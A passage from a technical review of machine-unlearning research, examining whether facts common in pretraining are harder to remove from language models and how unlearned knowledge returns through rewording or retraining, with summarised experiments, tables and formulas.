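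*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of variety, though it studies forgetting caused by learning new facts, not unlearning. The researchers taught a model facts one after another, using either a repeated statement or varied examples. Learning a fact raised the log-probability of a standard sentence for it, and they tracked how much of this gain remained as the model learned later facts. The gain shrank more for facts taught with repeated statements. Some of these facts no longer produced a correct answer to any test question, but they kept about 69% of the gain. Only three facts taught with varied examples were forgotten in this way. Most of the failed answers named the newest fact the model had learned, so later training had changed how the model answered the questions without erasing the old sentence.

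Varied wording thus seems to protect a fact from accidental forgetting, so it may plausibly also protect against deliberate unlearning. But both studies taught models their facts after pretraining, and Wu and colleagues' counts of 5 to 24 exposures are far below the thousands or millions for the capitals in Dolma. Other experiments have found fine-tuned knowledge easier to remove, so these results may not carry over to facts learned in pretraining.

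### When the unwanted fact shares a passage with others

Most text states several facts together. A biography might include a birth date that the person wants removed and career details that a developer wants to keep. To reproduce this, Wu and colleagues trained models on three versions of a passage that combined all the facts about each invented person. They compared four situations, and the results here are again averaged over the two methods and the two kinds of unlearning text.

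| Model and dataset | Each fact trained separately | One fact removed from a mixed passage | All facts in a passage removed | One fact removed, each in its own sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, Eval-DU+ | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Llama2-7B, TOFU+ | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.60 | not tested |
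| Qwen3-4B, TOFU+ | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.53 | not tested |

With mixed passages, several values are near 0.5, so removing a fact also removed about as much knowledge that the model was meant to keep. Writing each fact in its own sentence recovered nearly all of the loss for Llama2-7B and some of it for the other two models. The researchers suggest that a model trained on a passage about one person may attach all the facts to that person's name, so an update meant to remove one fact also affects the others.

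The layout of the text mattered more than tripling the exposure. Gemma2-2B saw each fact about 24 times in both versions, but its Norm-AUC was 0.65 when the facts were stated separately and 0.48 when they were combined into passages. Tripling exposure to only the forget set had lowered it by 0.05. The models also started with similar knowledge of the facts in both versions. In the preprint, Llama2-7B scored 0.46 on new wordings after training on passages and 0.47 after training on single sentences.

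These results are ambiguous for common facts. Each invented fact always appeared with the same other facts, as a private detail might if it occurs in only one biography. A fact such as France's capital appears in pretraining beside different facts each time, which may tie it less closely to any one of them. Sharing a passage could therefore make some rare facts hard to remove cleanly, and a comparison based only on exposure count would miss this effect.

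### Why deleting part of a network can spare common facts

Extra wordings may matter because of how the network stores a fact, and a few studies look there directly. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited a model's parameters without training it on a forget set. Loss curvature describes how sharply the loss bends when a parameter changes. For a weight matrix $W$, they approximated it as

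$$F_W \approx \mathbb{E}[g g^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[a a^\top],$$

where $a$ is the activation entering the matrix, $g$ is the gradient at its output, and the averages cover about 20 million tokens of text. The eigenvectors of the two averaged matrices split $W$ into components, each with its own curvature. A component that many inputs use has high average curvature. One that matters greatly to a few inputs has low average curvature, because the sharp directions of individual examples differ and largely cancel out.

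The edit keeps the highest-curvature components until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. The researchers applied it to parts of three late layers in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, with the share set at 60%. The model then recited 3.4% of memorised training passages exactly, down from 99.9%, while perplexity, a measure of error on ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. It kept 74–86% of its original accuracy on questions that required recalling facts.

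That average covers very different results for different kinds of fact. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive, and ordered them roughly by how often subject and answer occur together. Accuracy on the most frequent relations changed by a few points at most. On the least frequent, such as company and chief executive, it fell by 78% relative to the unedited model. Common facts survived an edit that removed many rarer ones, even though no loss term favoured them and the edit did not target any fact.

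The ordering is only approximate, because it comes from a measure of how strongly the older OLMo-1 had learned a regular structure for each relation, and OLMo-2 trained on different text. The relations also differ in difficulty, since a company changes its chief executive much more often than a country changes its largest city. The result also follows partly from how the edit works, because the method keeps whatever contributes most to a curvature average computed on training text, where common facts occur more often. The result supports the idea that common facts rely on widely shared components, but Merullo and colleagues don't claim that the edit fully removes anything, and they expect that suppressed text could return after further training.

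### Backup copies

A fact would also be hard to remove if the model held it in several places, each able to produce the answer alone. Researchers look for such redundancy by disabling part of a network (ablation) and checking what it can still do. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found no single layer that retrieves a given fact; recall took processing in several layers. It also describes earlier work in which other components took over when researchers disabled the usual ones. Some of these were attention heads (units that move information between words) that become active only when the main heads fail.

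*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the same fact can also depend on different parameters for different tasks. This could explain why unlearning an employer through questions left many of Krishnan and colleagues' biographies intact, since the updates would mostly have reached the parameters that answer questions. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) traced the return of answers that editing had supposedly replaced to particular attention heads in later layers, and report a similar pattern after unlearning.

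*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) measured redundancy by deleting random memory parameters from a model that stores facts in a bank of memory modules. The model still recalled 99.7% of single facts with a quarter of those parameters gone, and 79% with half gone. Accuracy on questions that chain two facts in unfamiliar combinations fell much faster, from 81% to 52% and then to 2%. Recall also collapsed when the researchers disabled the routing that selects stored content but left the content intact, much as suppression hides a fact without removing it. Ordinary language models lack this separate memory, so the percentages are weak evidence about Llama or OLMo.

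No one has firmly linked these findings to how often a fact appeared in training. Repeated training in many contexts could plausibly build several routes to the same answer. An unlearning update would then weaken the active route, while a backup that contributes little would receive almost no gradient. The curvature study links survival to approximate frequency but doesn't count how many places hold a fact, and the ablation results described here show backup routes but don't relate them to frequency. A direct test would train a model on facts with known exposure counts, then measure how much of the network researchers must disable before it loses each one.

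### Changing a popular fact can disturb its neighbours

Common facts may also be hard to remove because they are connected to many others, so removing one does more damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, tested this idea for updating, which replaces an answer instead of removing it. They built a graph of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata, in which two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. They measured a fact's popularity by the number of facts in the graph with the same answer.

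Each run used LoRA to teach a model a false replacement, such as Lyon for Paris as the capital of France. The training data included 150 questions about the new fact and 500 unrelated ones to limit general damage. The researchers then asked about facts one to five steps away in the graph that the model had answered correctly before, and recorded how many the model now got wrong.

In all four models (2 to 31 billion parameters), popular facts were more likely than rare ones to become wrong after a nearby update. Name similarity explained little of this, since its correlation with error was only 0.05. Updating popular facts also generally caused more errors in other facts, though this pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B.

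Another of their tables weakens the claim that changes to popular facts spread more errors. In an experiment with ten facts of each kind and no protection for other knowledge, updates to rare facts made 85.1% of the tested neighbours wrong, compared with 80.5% for popular facts. Losing so many neighbouring answers after changing one fact also suggests that the updates were very destructive, which leaves little room for popularity to make a difference. The finding that popular facts are vulnerable to changes in neighbouring facts has better support.

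Popularity here also differs from exposure count. Its rank correlation with how often an entity's name occurs in a sample of Wikipedia was only 0.31, and with page views 0.24. The measure counts how many facts share an answer, and the United States scores highest. Shared answers may also have caused the extra damage from DUET's popular city facts, but a fact can share its answer with thousands of others and still be rare.

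Zhang and colleagues also found some signs of shared machinery. In all three models they checked, attention to the entity in neighbouring questions changed more after updates to popular facts than after updates to rare ones. Results were mixed for questions further away in the graph. They also tried to limit the damage by training the model to preserve its original answers to 100 other questions. On Qwen3.5-9B, this reduced the share of neighbours that became wrong from 79.8% to 68.0% when the preserved questions had popular answers, to 71.6% when they had rare answers, and to 74.7% when they were chosen at random from outside the most connected facts.

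Popular facts seem easy to damage in this experiment but hard to remove with the curvature edit. The two results are compatible if common facts depend on components that many facts share. Merullo and colleagues deleted the parts of the network that few inputs use and left the shared ones in place, whereas fine-tuning on a false answer changes the shared components directly. Unlearning by gradient ascent is more like fine-tuning, since it also updates whichever parameters produce the answer. If common facts do depend on shared components, they could take more effort to remove and still be easy to damage by accident, but no one has tested both in the same model.

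## Does unlearned knowledge come back more easily when it was common?

A fact can survive unlearning by resisting or returning. It resists if the model never stops producing it in some form. It returns if the model stops giving the answer but later gives it again, after further training or in response to a different prompt. The biographies that small models could still complete after unlearning the matching questions show resistance. The disputed rise in ROUGE-L scores for DUET's popular facts during unlearning was not a return either, because the pretrained model had not stopped giving those answers.

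None of the relearning studies in this report sorted facts by how often they appeared in pretraining, so they give no direct evidence on whether common facts return more easily after unlearning.

Theory doesn't settle whether common facts come back more easily after unlearning. The toy model with two possible answers stores only the margin between them for each fact, so a common fact and a rare one would come back at the same speed if unlearning pushed them down to the same margin. In a real model, common facts might still return sooner, because stopping unlearning at the same time for all facts could leave the common ones just below the level at which the model gives the answer. A fact that appeared in many contexts might also have a backup route to the answer that unlearning never weakened. Detecting such a route would require comparing facts that the model had lost to the same degree.

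### Ways of bringing a fact back

Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn a hundred capital cities, including Beijing. The easiest way to check whether the model still knows a capital is to reword the question, reverse it ("Beijing is the capital of which country?") or ask something that depends on the answer. This involves no further training, so it can't teach the model the fact.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using questions that kept close to the source's wording and more natural ones. The wording made no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons, so an unlearned model that answers only the reworded question probably still holds the fact. Failing a reversed question is weak evidence of removal, because reversed questions are harder even for models that haven't unlearned anything.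 GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it stored when the question ran in the same direction as the source, and 74% when it ran the other way.

A stronger check is to retrain the model on some of the unlearned facts and test it on the others. For example, the developer might retrain it on 80 of the capitals and ask about the remaining 20. Learning that Aruba's capital is Oranjestad gives no information about China's, so if the model does better than guessing, it must have kept some knowledge of those 20. Researchers can also train the model on text unrelated to anything it unlearned. If the capitals come back after that, unlearning had only made them harder to retrieve.

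Other tests retrain the model on the unlearned facts themselves and measure how fast it recovers. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the model's remaining error over $K$ steps of retraining:

$$\mathrm{RCD}^K = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \left[\Phi(\theta_t; D_f) - \Phi(\theta^*; D_f)\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the error on the forget set, $\theta_t$ is the model's parameters after $t$ steps, and $\theta^*$ is the parameters of a model fully trained on that set. A small total means the model relearned quickly, which suggests that much of the knowledge survived unlearning. Tran and Woo designed the measure for models that classify or generate images, and did not group their data by how often the model had seen it.

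Recovery time means little without a baseline. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that the number of steps a model takes to regain a fact doesn't show whether it is recovering a hidden fact or learning it afresh.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) compares relearning with learning from random parameters. The experiment used rules for generating sequences, arranged in levels, rather than facts. Fine-tuning first stopped the network from using some of the rules, and much later its internal representations of them faded too. Between those two points, the network relearned the rules at several levels much faster than a new network learned them. After the representations had faded, it kept this advantage only at the top level. If unlearning works the same way, a common fact that needs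 a longer unlearning run to suppress could also be removed more thoroughly. This is a guess, because the experiment did not compare common rules with rare ones.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger distinguish removing a fact from making it harder to access. By their definition, unlearning removes the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if the resulting parameters would be no different had the true year been 1949, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, $I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$, where $Y$ is the answer, $U(\theta)$ is the parameters after unlearning, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

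Nobody can compute how much knowledge remains in a large model after unlearning, so one study used retraining to estimate it. For each of four sets of 785 questions, the researchers made Llama 3 8B unlearn the facts, written as plain sentences. They then retrained the model on 628 of the questions in multiple-choice form and tested it on the other 157. Three of the sets covered knowledge from pretraining, namely the years of major twentieth-century events, academic questions from MMLU, and questions about hazardous subjects from the WMDP benchmark. The fourth contained randomly generated names and birth years, which the model learned through fine-tuning.

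The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The main comparison used runs that lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Deeb and Roger defined the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 questions after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, this rate was at least 88% with every method. For the birth years, it was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two.

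Guessing inflates both recovery rates. A model that had never seen the birth years reached up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so a recovery rate below 35% means that almost nothing came back. The rate for the pretrained facts is only somewhat inflated. If the original model scored 80% and chance is 25%, a recovery rate of 88% means the model regained about 83% of what it knew beyond guessing.

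The result for birth years changed before publication. According to the researchers' post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a reviewer found that some names in the first version had two different birthdays. Retraining recovered the unlearned birthdays in that version, but not after the researchers corrected the data. The results for pretrained knowledge stayed the same.

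Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could detect knowledge that was certainly still in the model. They taught a model the birth years while keeping the later half of its layers frozen, then unlearned some of them by changing only the later half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test could still miss hidden facts if each one were stored in a different part of the network, because retraining on some would not recover the others.

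Deeb and Roger did not sort facts by exposure. The contrast between pretrained facts and birth years may reflect exposure, since major historical events must appear in a great many documents. But the two sets were also learned at different stages, and Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The historical events would allow a better test, because researchers could sort them by page views and compare how many come back in each half.

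### Shared sentence form

Later work examined which new training data makes unlearned facts return. The BLUR benchmark had suggested that the data's topic mattered most. For example, after a model unlearned trivia about Harry Potter, training it on descriptions of the characters restored more answers than training it on filler text.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found two problems with that comparison. The sets of training text differed in size, so some models received more updates than others, and recovery rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss its peak. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, restored about as much knowledge as descriptions of the characters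 did.

A follow-up experiment tested sentence form directly with TOFU's invented authors. After Llama-2-7B had unlearned ten of them, it was retrained on one of two sets of questions, then asked for the full name of the author born in a certain city on a certain date. One set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. The second set brought back the unlearned names more strongly with all three unlearning methods tried. When the model had unlearned through 50 steps of gradient ascent, the second set restored names within a few updates, while the first restored none, even though its questions contained the missing names.

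Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to which part of the answer unlearning had suppressed. TOFU's answers repeat a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is" before the name itself. During unlearning, the loss rose more on the stock phrase than on the name, so the model had mostly lost the ability to begin the answer. Retraining on other questions of the same form restored the phrase, and the model could then produce the name.

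They propose rewording the questions in varied ways before unlearning. With reworded questions, names that the model had unlearned for 50 steps did not return in the gradient-ascent test. The model also needed fewer unlearning steps, and its average score on the retain set was 0.31 instead of 0.16. Varied wording during unlearning seems to help the developer, although Wu and colleagues had found that varied wording of a fact during training makes it slightly harder to remove selectively.

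Sentence form explains the results on real knowledge less well. Yoon and colleagues measured similarity in form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, on a scale where 1 means identical. The character descriptions scored 0.19 against the Harry Potter questions, and the pseudo-Latin scored 0.18. They argue that this is why both restored the knowledge equally well. But if descriptions of Harry Potter score almost the same as pseudo-Latin, both scores may be close to what any unrelated text would get. It is equally possible that the knowledge was so lightly suppressed that almost any training brought it back.

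None of these comparisons sorted facts by how often they appeared in pretraining, and TOFU uses only fictional authors. Sentence form would still matter in an experiment that did sort them. Questions about capitals all have the same form, so retraining on any of them could restore both a common answer like Beijing and a rare one like Oranjestad. If the common facts still came back faster, sentence form could not be the reason.

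### Does earlier exposure help a model learn a fact again?

Ordinary fine-tuning offers some indirect evidence on the effect of exposure. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models to match biomedical terms to their database identifiers worked better for frequent identifiers, up to the point where the model already knew them well. Gains were negligible for identifiers of disease symptoms and similar traits, which appeared about 1/200 as often as gene identifiers in a large collection of biomedical papers.

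*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that latent knowledge, which a model has stored but doesn't reliably give as an answer, was the strongest predictor of which trait identifiers the model learned. A common fact may similarly remain largely stored after unlearning, even if the model rarely gives it as an answer. If the analogy holds, it should return sooner than a rare fact.

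The analogy is limited because neither experiment tested unlearning and the kinds of identifier differ in more than frequency. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* also measured which correct answers the model lost while learning others. Neither latent knowledge nor popularity in the corpus significantly predicted these losses, but including a term in the fine-tuning data made its loss about 90% less likely. So prior exposure may help a model learn a fact without protecting it from later loss.

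### Connected knowledge leaks after one method but not another

Common facts usually involve well-connected subjects, and Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested whether connections predict what leaks after unlearning. They built a network of names from the Harry Potter books, linking names that occur in the same chapter, and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010. They gave each question a score,

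$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \sum_{n \in N_x} \mathrm{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n)},$$

where $N_x$ is the set of names in the question, $\mathrm{freq}(n)$ is how often a name occurs in it and $\mathrm{hops}(n)$ is how many links separate that name from the nearest central figure. They took 300 questions about Harry Potter from earlier work, wrote 300 in the same style about the senators, and made three persuasive versions of each, such as one from a supposed records official at Hogwarts. Then they tested four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, before and after unlearning.

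One unlearning method, WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to give generic continuations in place of the unwanted details. The other, GA+KL, combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on retained text. The table gives the range, across subjects and models, of the correlation between a question's score and correct recall.

| Stage | Correlation between score and recall |
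|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After WHP | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

After WHP, the model was still more likely to answer questions about well-connected names, but after GA+KL it was less likely to answer them in all eight combinations of subject and model. Shah and colleagues argue that WHP overrides the answer but leaves the underlying connections intact, while gradient ascent repeatedly damages parameters that many connected facts share. The GA+KL result counts against a simple rule that connected facts persist, and it fits Llama's gradient-ascent results in UNLamb.

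The correlations are small, though, and even 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in recall. The score also describes the wording of a question, not the fact it asks about. Shah and colleagues showed this by rewriting low-scoring questions to mention more names without changing what they asked. The rewriting raised recall from 11% to 69% after WHP and lowered it from 13% to 4% after GA+KL. Removing names from high-scoring questions had the opposite effects, lowering recall from 74% to 12% after WHP and raising it from 37% to 62% after GA+KL.

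Shah and colleagues read these shifts as evidence that connectedness causes the difference in leakage. But the starting values after GA+KL don't fit the negative correlation, because the high-scoring questions began at 37% and the low-scoring ones at 13%. The versions that appealed to authority don't fit it either. They had the highest average scores, so the models should have done worst on them after GA+KL, but in all eight combinations the models answered them correctly 5 to 17 percentage points more often than the original questions. The change of sign is therefore less certain than the correlations alone suggest.

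This experiment measured leakage by asking questions in new ways and involved no retraining. Shah and colleagues also didn't sort facts by exposure, since their links come from the books and Wikipedia articles rather than from counts in the pretraining text. They warn that a public figure's details will be harder to remove than a private person's. Their WHP results support that warning, but their GA+KL results suggest the opposite.

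### Rare facts may be stored but hard to recall

Calderon and colleagues did not test unlearning, but their work gives reason to doubt that rare facts are thoroughly removed when a model stops answering questions about them after unlearning. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that led up to it. They then tested recall with direct and reversed questions, without the passage. They compared popular and rare facts by taking the top and bottom fifths by page views.

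Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without reasoning before answering, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. The other leading models also had a small gap in storage and a much larger one in recall. Letting Gemini-3-Pro reason before answering improved recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

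These results suggest how unlearning tests could overstate the removal of rare facts. If an unlearning run made every stored fact slightly harder to recall, rare facts might disappear from the model's answers first because the model could barely recall them to begin with. Dividing each group's score by its starting value, as Krishnan and colleagues did, corrects for facts the model couldn't answer at the start, but not for those it could only just answer. Testing the model with the original passage, or letting it reason first, would show whether the rare facts were still there.

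This argument applies best to the largest models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and popular and rare facts differed much more in how often they were stored in small models. Most unlearning experiments use models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, which may never have stored many rare facts. Even the rare facts in Calderon and colleagues' test came from Wikipedia, so they were probably far more common in pretraining than a private phone number. The passage could also have helped a model infer some answers, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable ones.

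### Rare personal details leave clearer traces

A study of personal records seems to contradict the claim that rare information is easier to remove. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B on texts such as Enron emails. In the emails, Houston's area code, 713, occurs 135,307 times and Allentown's, 484, occurs once. They unlearned randomly chosen emails containing phone numbers, then repeated the experiment with the area codes in those emails changed to 484. They also unlearned a set of real emails with rare area codes.

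They measured how well an outside observer could tell whether an email had been in the training data. The observer's tool, a membership inference attack, relies on the model giving higher probability to text it has trained on. Its success, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks an email from the forget set above one the model never saw. Leakage compares the unlearned model with one retrained without those emails:

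$$\mathrm{PL} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{retrained}}}.$$

The ideal value is zero. A positive value means that traces of the emails remain, and a negative one means that the model now assigns them a lower probability than the retrained model does. The following results are for phone numbers, using an attack based on the model's loss.

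| Model | Random emails | Same emails with a rare area code | Real emails with rare area codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, before unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| GPT-2, after gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| Llama-2 7B, before unlearning | 0.060 | 0.242 | 0.172 |
| Llama-2 7B, after gradient ascent | −0.562 | −0.430 | −0.464 |

Wei and colleagues found at least 20% more leakage for the rare groups in most settings, across unlearning methods, attacks and datasets. But the gap existed before unlearning, so it comes largely from how fine-tuning stored the emails. The gap reverses in some Llama-2 results, where gradient ascent pushed the model too far on all three groups and the random emails ended up furthest from zero.

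Wei and colleagues sorted emails by the frequency of their area code, not by how often the model saw each email, and every email went through the same five epochs of fine-tuning. A model can predict a Houston number fairly well from thousands of others, so training on one more changes the probability it gives very little. Training on the email with the 484 number changes the probability more, and the attack detects this. This is close to memorisation as Zhao and colleagues define it, which is also strongest for unusual examples.

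The attack also doesn't ask the model for anyone's phone number, so it can detect traces of an email even when the model can't state the fact in it. It could therefore be easier to tell that a person with an unusual detail was in the training data, even after the model has unlearned the email and no longer gives the number when asked.

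## Are newer models harder to unlearn from because they were trained on more text?

Developers now train models of a given size on far more text than they did a few years ago. A fact that appears at rate $r$ per token in a text of $T$ tokens appears $n = rT$ times, so if $r$ stays the same, $n$ grows in proportion to $T$. If repetition makes a fact harder to unlearn, newer models should be harder to unlearn from.

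Newer models have clearly been trained on more text. It is less certain that a given fact appears at the same rate in the larger datasets, and some experiments suggest that how firmly a model retains a fact doesn't depend only on how many times the fact appeared.

### From Llama 2 to Llama 3

According to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), Llama-2-7B was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion. The two models are almost the same size, but they differ in design, tokenization and mix of training text, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of token count. The amount of training text has grown more slowly for the OLMo models. Dolma, the corpus for the first OLMo-7B, has 2.6 trillion tokens, and OLMo-2-7B was trained on roughly 4 trillion, according to *Revisiting the Past* (2025). Mozafari and colleagues searched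 7.4 trillion tokens of text used to train two later OLMo models.

A fact that occurs once in every billion tokens appears 1,800 times in Llama 2's training text and 15,000 times in the newer Llama model's, or 8.3 times as often. If Llama 2's total is rounded up to 2 trillion tokens, the ratio is 7.5.

This 8.3-fold increase is slightly less than the tenfold gap in Krishnan and colleagues' invented biographies and far smaller than the gaps in their OLMo experiments, where the median counts of common and rare facts differed by factors of 172 to 823. With that increase, the median rare capital would rise from 4,897 co-occurrences to about 41,000, which is still within the range of the rare group. The median rare ZSRE question would rise from 226 to about 1,900, roughly the median of the middle group. The increase in a fact's count from one generation to the next is therefore much smaller than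 the gap between common and rare facts within the same model.

The comparison has a more serious flaw. In both of Krishnan and colleagues' experiments, the common and rare facts came from the same training text, so the common facts appeared both more times and at a higher rate. A larger corpus with the same mix raises the count of every fact, including those the model should keep, but leaves each fact's rate unchanged.

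Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments came closer to testing this. Tripling the exposure of every fact made unlearning slightly more selective, but tripling it only for the facts to be removed made unlearning less selective. The datasets were small and the extra exposures also varied the wording, but the first result is the opposite of what we would expect if training on more text made models harder to unlearn from.

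### Is it the count or the rate that matters?

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted the same passages, fictional biographies and test questions into both corpora, repeating each item up to 256 times. At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus memorised the inserted text less well on nearly every task than the one trained on the smaller corpus. They conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus.

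They also trained 1-billion-parameter models with the insertions confined to one part of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model hadn't memorised them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained with the copies spread throughout. So training on later text makes a model forget what it learned earlier, unless the fact keeps appearing.

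A simple formula shows what this could mean for newer models. Suppose each appearance of a fact adds $g$ to the strength with which the model holds it, and each token of training removes a small fraction $\delta$ of that strength. After $T$ tokens, the strength is

$$s(T) = \frac{g\,r}{\delta}\left(1 - e^{-\delta T}\right).$$

While $\delta T$ is small, this is close to $g\,r\,T$, so strength grows with the exposure count. Once $\delta T$ is large, strength levels off at $g\,r/\delta$, and training on more text with the fact at the same rate adds almost nothing. If $\delta T$ was 0.01 for the older model, 8.3 times as many tokens would make the fact about 8 times as strong. If $\delta T$ was 1, the fact would be only 1.6 times as strong, and if it was 5, there would be almost no gain.

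The formula is much simpler than real training, where the learning rate also changes, and nobody has measured $\delta$ for facts in a model like Llama 3. It does reproduce the main Hubble results, that the same number of copies leaves a weaker trace in a longer run and that early copies fade. But Wei and colleagues compared equal numbers of copies, and the argument about model generations needs a comparison at equal rates. Their design nearly allows one, because four copies in 100 billion tokens is one per 25 billion and 16 copies in 500 billion is one per 31 billion. If the 16 copies left the stronger trace, a larger corpus would strengthen facts even at a fixed rate.

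Very rare facts probably make up a smaller share of a larger training set, because a phone number on a single web page doesn't appear more often when a developer adds trillions of tokens from other pages. In the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens, a membership inference attack based on the model's loss had an AUC of 0.538 for biographies inserted once, hardly better than guessing. The AUC was 0.897 for 16 copies and 1.0 for 64. A newer model trained on more text might therefore memorize such one-off details less strongly than an older model of the same size. The generation argument applies mainly to facts that many independent documents repeat, such as capital cities.

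### What developers do to the text

Even a common fact may not appear at the same rate in newer training data, because developers also change the mix of text. Deduplication removes copies of the same document, so a legal notice from ten thousand websites may appear only once. It has little effect on how often a football result appears if ten thousand people describe it in their own words. The corpus used for Hubble had already been deduplicated.

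Removing exact copies from the training text may leave the model with the remaining facts in a more usable form. Wei and colleagues trained Hubble models on reworded biographies instead of identical copies. For people with heavily repeated biographies, someone who knew only the person's name could infer other details more accurately from the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings than from the one trained on copies. Training on reworded test questions had no such benefit, since the model failed to answer the original questions.

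Filtering can raise or lower the rate. A filter that favours encyclopaedic pages would raise the rate of well-known facts, while adding more computer code would lower it. Synthetic text, which is written by another model, could also favour common facts if that model mentions Paris more often than Oranjestad. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) reports that Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, was trained on synthetic text, but we can't tell from this how often particular facts occurred in it.

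Some developers may also train a model on the same text more than once. A second pass doubles every exposure count but adds no new wordings. A model trained twice on 7.5 trillion tokens is exposed to each fact as often as one trained once on 15 trillion different tokens, but in half as many documents. Token totals alone don't distinguish these cases. To offset the growth from Llama 2 to Llama 3, changes to the training data would have to cut a fact's rate to about an eighth of what it was. That is plausible for copied text but less so for a widely stated fact such as the capital of France.

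A larger corpus also contains more discussion of a fact's subject, which might reinforce the fact. Hubble gives a little evidence against a strong effect. The researchers inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into the training data equally often. The 1-billion-parameter models memorised both about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorised the popular ones only slightly better. But this tested word-for-word memorisation, and the surrounding discussion may matter more for facts.

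### Larger models

Newer model families often include larger models too, so the effect of size is easy to confuse with that of extra text. Krishnan and colleagues held the training text fixed and found that larger models kept more of the biographies they were meant to forget. In UNLamb, the effect of popularity seemed to grow with model size, but the smaller models had barely learned the facts.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested the effect of model size within one generation by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on TOFU's invented authors and then unlearning some of them. Before unlearning, doubling the number of parameters raised the ROUGE score by about 20% on the original questions (a power-law exponent of 0.269) and by about 8% on reworded questions (an exponent of 0.111). After unlearning, scores on the forgotten authors were in a similar range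 at every size, and the larger models kept more of their other knowledge.

One of the two methods, MASC, stops once the model no longer strongly prefers the original answer on a sample of the forget set. This rule alone would push models of every size towards a similar endpoint. The other method, SimNPO, has no such rule but gave the same pattern, which makes the result more convincing. However, the result concerns facts from fine-tuning, which every model saw equally often.

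A model's size also affects which facts it learns at all. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks, comparing the order of two tokens and adding them in modular arithmetic. The examples appeared at frequencies from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare versions, and they also answered examples they hadn't trained on.

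The researchers explain this with a simplified model in which tasks compete for space in the network. Each feature of a task has a utility,

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is how often task $k$ occurs and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much its feature $j$ helps. A network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the highest utility, however long it trains. In a small network, updates for common tasks also overwrite what it has just learned about a rare one. In a larger network, those updates shrink once it has learned the common tasks, and the rare task can build up from one appearance to the next. When Huang and colleagues inserted the same number of examples in widely spaced groups, the models learned the task less well, which fits this account.

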